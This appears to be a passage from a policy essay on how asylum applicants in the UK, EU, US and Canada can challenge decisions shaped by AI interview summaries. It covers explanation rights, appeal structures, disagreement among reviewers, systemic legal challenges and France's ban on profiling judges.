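In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

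An asylum authority whose caseworkers nearly always followed a predicted chance of success would be in much the same position as the bank. The ruling fits a summary less well, because a summary contains no recommendation. The authority would also say that its caseworkers weigh the whole file, and to show otherwise Mariam would need evidence about their habits that only the authority has.

The AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by giving people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions, even those made by a person. But this right depends on the high-risk classification, so it is of little use before December 2027. A caseworker also can't explain an influence they didn't notice, so an authority could supplement their account with a log of what the aid produced and which transcript pages the caseworker opened.

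Asylum applicants in the United States may now receive less explanation. The July 2026 rule (DHS, 2026) removed the requirement that a letter referring a claim to court assess the applicant's credibility. DHS says this saves drafting time and lets officers focus on the actual reason for a referral when it isn't credibility. That is sensible if credibility played no part. But suppose a similarity flag makes an officer distrust Mariam, and the officer refers her claim as a matter of discretion. The officer no longer has to decide first whether she is eligible, and the letter might not mention the distrust.

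In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man objected that immigration software called Chinook had contributed to the refusal of his work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and that the court's task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had played a part. Under this approach, applicants do not have to prove anything about the software. However, an officer can write reasonable reasons from an incomplete summary, and a judge who concentrates on those reasons may not notice what is missing.

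### Reaching a reviewer who can change the result

A British appeal currently gives claimants good protection against a bad summary, because a First-tier Tribunal judge considers the facts afresh. Mariam could describe the second visit in person and win without learning about the tool. But she would have to wait. In June 2026, more than 120,000 asylum appellants were in the queue, and an appeal took 61 weeks on average, according to Bell's *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)* (2026).

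The government wants to replace this tribunal with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The Bill that would create it is not yet law, and the House of Commons sent it to the Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Under UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, the Home Secretary would appoint the authority's chair and professional standards officer, and its first chief executive and chief appeals officer. The chief executive would appoint the adjudicators, and only the senior ones would need legal experience.

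The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, defends this by noting that magistrates and parole board members make weighty decisions without law degrees. That is a fair answer when the task is spotting a missing police visit. Bell is more worried about independence. The Home Office would fund the authority and could attach conditions to the money, perhaps including targets that left too little time for each case. The Bill forbids ministers to seek influence over particular decisions through special access to adjudicators, but they would not need such access to set targets. The Home Office would then supply the summary, defend the refusal and fund the body that reviewed it.

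Under clause 1(8) of the Immigration and Asylum Bill, a claimant could challenge most of the authority's decisions only by asking the authority to review them or by appealing to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. Judicial review in the ordinary courts would not be available. UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026) includes one proposal to delete this restriction and another to abolish the appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but the version that reached the Lords contains both the restriction and the appeal. The warning reported in EIN's *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny* is slightly overstated, because a judge could still correct legal errors. In most cases, however, no judge would hear the facts afresh.

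Weaker appeals could also make the summary tool harder to defend in court. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from sending people back to a real risk of torture, and requires them to assess that risk rigorously. The barristers think AI aids can be compatible with this duty if there are enough safeguards, including a robust appeals process.

In the US, an applicant referred under the July rule could lose twice without speaking to anyone, because the immigration judge may sometimes deny the claim without a hearing. Four legal services organisations have sued over the rule, arguing that DHS should have consulted the public first and that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to law. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) lists their complaint but no ruling.

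A Justice Department rule of February 2026 would have weakened the next stage by requiring the Board of Immigration Appeals to dismiss each appeal from a judge's decision unless a majority of its permanent members voted to consider it. In March, a federal judge in Washington set aside the rule's main provisions before they took effect, because the department had not first invited public comment. The department could fix this procedural defect by inviting comment and trying again.

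In the EU, asylum applicants have a right to a court that examines both the facts and the law afresh. Canada's Refugee Appeal Division can also replace the original decision with its own.

### Why disagreement among reviewers weakens an appeal

A right of appeal helps only if the reviewer recognises the mistake, and reviewers disagree. Suppose a fault in the summary tool causes 1,000 people to be wrongly refused asylum, and 700 of them appeal. Half of the appeals go to judges who allow 20 per cent of appeals, and half to judges who allow 80 per cent. Then 350 people win, and 650 are left with a wrongful refusal. Appellants who go before the second group of judges are four times as likely to win as those who go before the first.

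The Home Office would also learn little about its tool from these results. Officials can treat the refusal as sound if a strict judge dismisses Mariam's appeal, and put the result down to the judge if a generous one allows it.

Disagreement causes a different difficulty when reviewers can correct only legal errors, because they often ask whether a mistake could have affected the result. Suppose Mariam proves that the summary left out the second visit and that the caseworker never read about it in the transcript. A judge who thinks her claim is weak may say she would have lost anyway, while one who thinks it is strong will say the omission mattered.

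Some courts must also defer to the original decision. A US federal appeals court must accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to reach the opposite conclusion. Canada's Federal Court generally asks whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it would have decided the same way. If half of adjudicators would grant Mariam's claim and half would refuse it, these courts will usually uphold either result. An aid is most likely to change the decision in close claims like hers, where deferential review is least likely to correct it.

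Greater agreement among judges would not necessarily help Mariam. If every judge believed that a person in real danger flees at once, she would lose before all of them. She would be better off with a remedy that didn't depend on what the reviewer thought of her claim. For example, an authority could promise a new decision, by a different caseworker working without the summary, to anyone whose summary omitted or changed an important fact. Reviewers could check the summary against the transcript without agreeing on whether she deserves asylum. They might still disagree about which facts are important, so the authority should define these in advance. The authority would also have to show claimants their summaries.

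### Challenging the system as a whole

A challenge to the system can succeed without showing that any particular refusal was wrong. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. It relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their policies affect different groups. This kind of case suits asylum because a court can find out what a department checked even if nobody can tell which claims deserved to succeed.

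The barristers outline a similar case against the Home Office. Public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before making decisions, and the barristers think this duty is especially demanding in asylum. They would expect the department to have measured how often each tool is inaccurate and how it affects decisions, tested for discrimination, and considered alternatives that don't use AI. The Home Office can cite its pilots in its defence, and Norris told Parliament that it completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots began. But according to Open Rights Group, it has released the data protection assessments only in redacted form. Outsiders can't tell how thorough either set of assessments was.

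The barristers describe the failure to inform claimants as "likely unlawful", and mostly describe the other problems as risks. Campaigners have made their opinion sound more sweeping. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says it found the tools "likely unlawful". The paper also reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the principles in the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments. The barristers think the Home Office is unlikely to have a direct legal duty to follow the whole Playbook, but a court could still use it when deciding what was fair or reasonable.

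EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes Open Rights Group as saying that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by asylum applicants. Organisations may find it easier to bring such a case than applicants who don't know whether a tool summarised their interview. In 2020, a challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove led the Home Office to withdraw a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality. The withdrawal helped later applicants, but the case ended without a judgment that others could rely on.

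An inspector can look at many files without waiting for anyone to sue. But the UK's immigration inspectorate makes recommendations to the Home Secretary and can't order the department to change or suspend a tool. Alsherif and Deen also want the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information to examine the AI summaries of country notes. This is a good idea because experts on a country can recognise what a summary has left out.

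If the British appeals authority is created, the parliamentary ombudsman will be able to investigate its administration but not its adjudication. The government's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill, As Amended (Amendment Paper)* (2026), also excludes anything staff do on an adjudicator's authority. If an adjudicator asked staff to produce an AI summary of an appeal, the ombudsman probably could not investigate a complaint about it.

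Researchers could test the tools properly if they had a random sample of transcripts and summaries, under strict rules to protect claimants. At present they depend on freedom of information requests. According to Open Rights Group's *New report*, officials routinely cite national security to refuse these requests or to redact the answers until they are meaningless, though this is a campaign group's description. Some secrecy about border security is reasonable, but secrecy about the error rate of a tool that summarises interviews is much harder to justify.

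### France's ban on profiling judges

In 2019 France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide cases. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The ban also covers the administrative courts, which hear immigration cases. A few years earlier, the lawyer Michaël Benesty had used published rulings to show that some presiding judges in those courts rejected far more appeals against deportation orders than others.

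France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges and help litigants choose a favourable court. The figures can also be unfair to individual judges. French judges often decide in panels, so a presiding judge's record partly reflects colleagues' votes, and courts don't necessarily assign cases at random. The American experience strengthens the argument about pressure, since a government that wants fewer asylum grants could use judges' grant rates to choose whom to dismiss.

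But a government can often compile statistics on named judges from its own records, so a ban on publishing them gives judges limited protection from the government. The ban does more to stop outsiders, since studies like *Refugee Roulette* and TRAC's reports could be criminal in France. It also preserves an advantage for lawyers who appear before the same judges every week, because they will still learn who is strict, while an applicant without a lawyer won't know.

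Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using pseudonyms, as Zambrano did with French custody rulings. They could then show that one judge grants 5 per cent of similar claims and another 88 per cent, or test whether an aid narrows that gap, without naming either judge. In a small court, readers might still guess the judges' identities. If they couldn't, Mariam could learn how widely the judges in her court differed, but not whether the judge hearing her appeal granted few claims or many.
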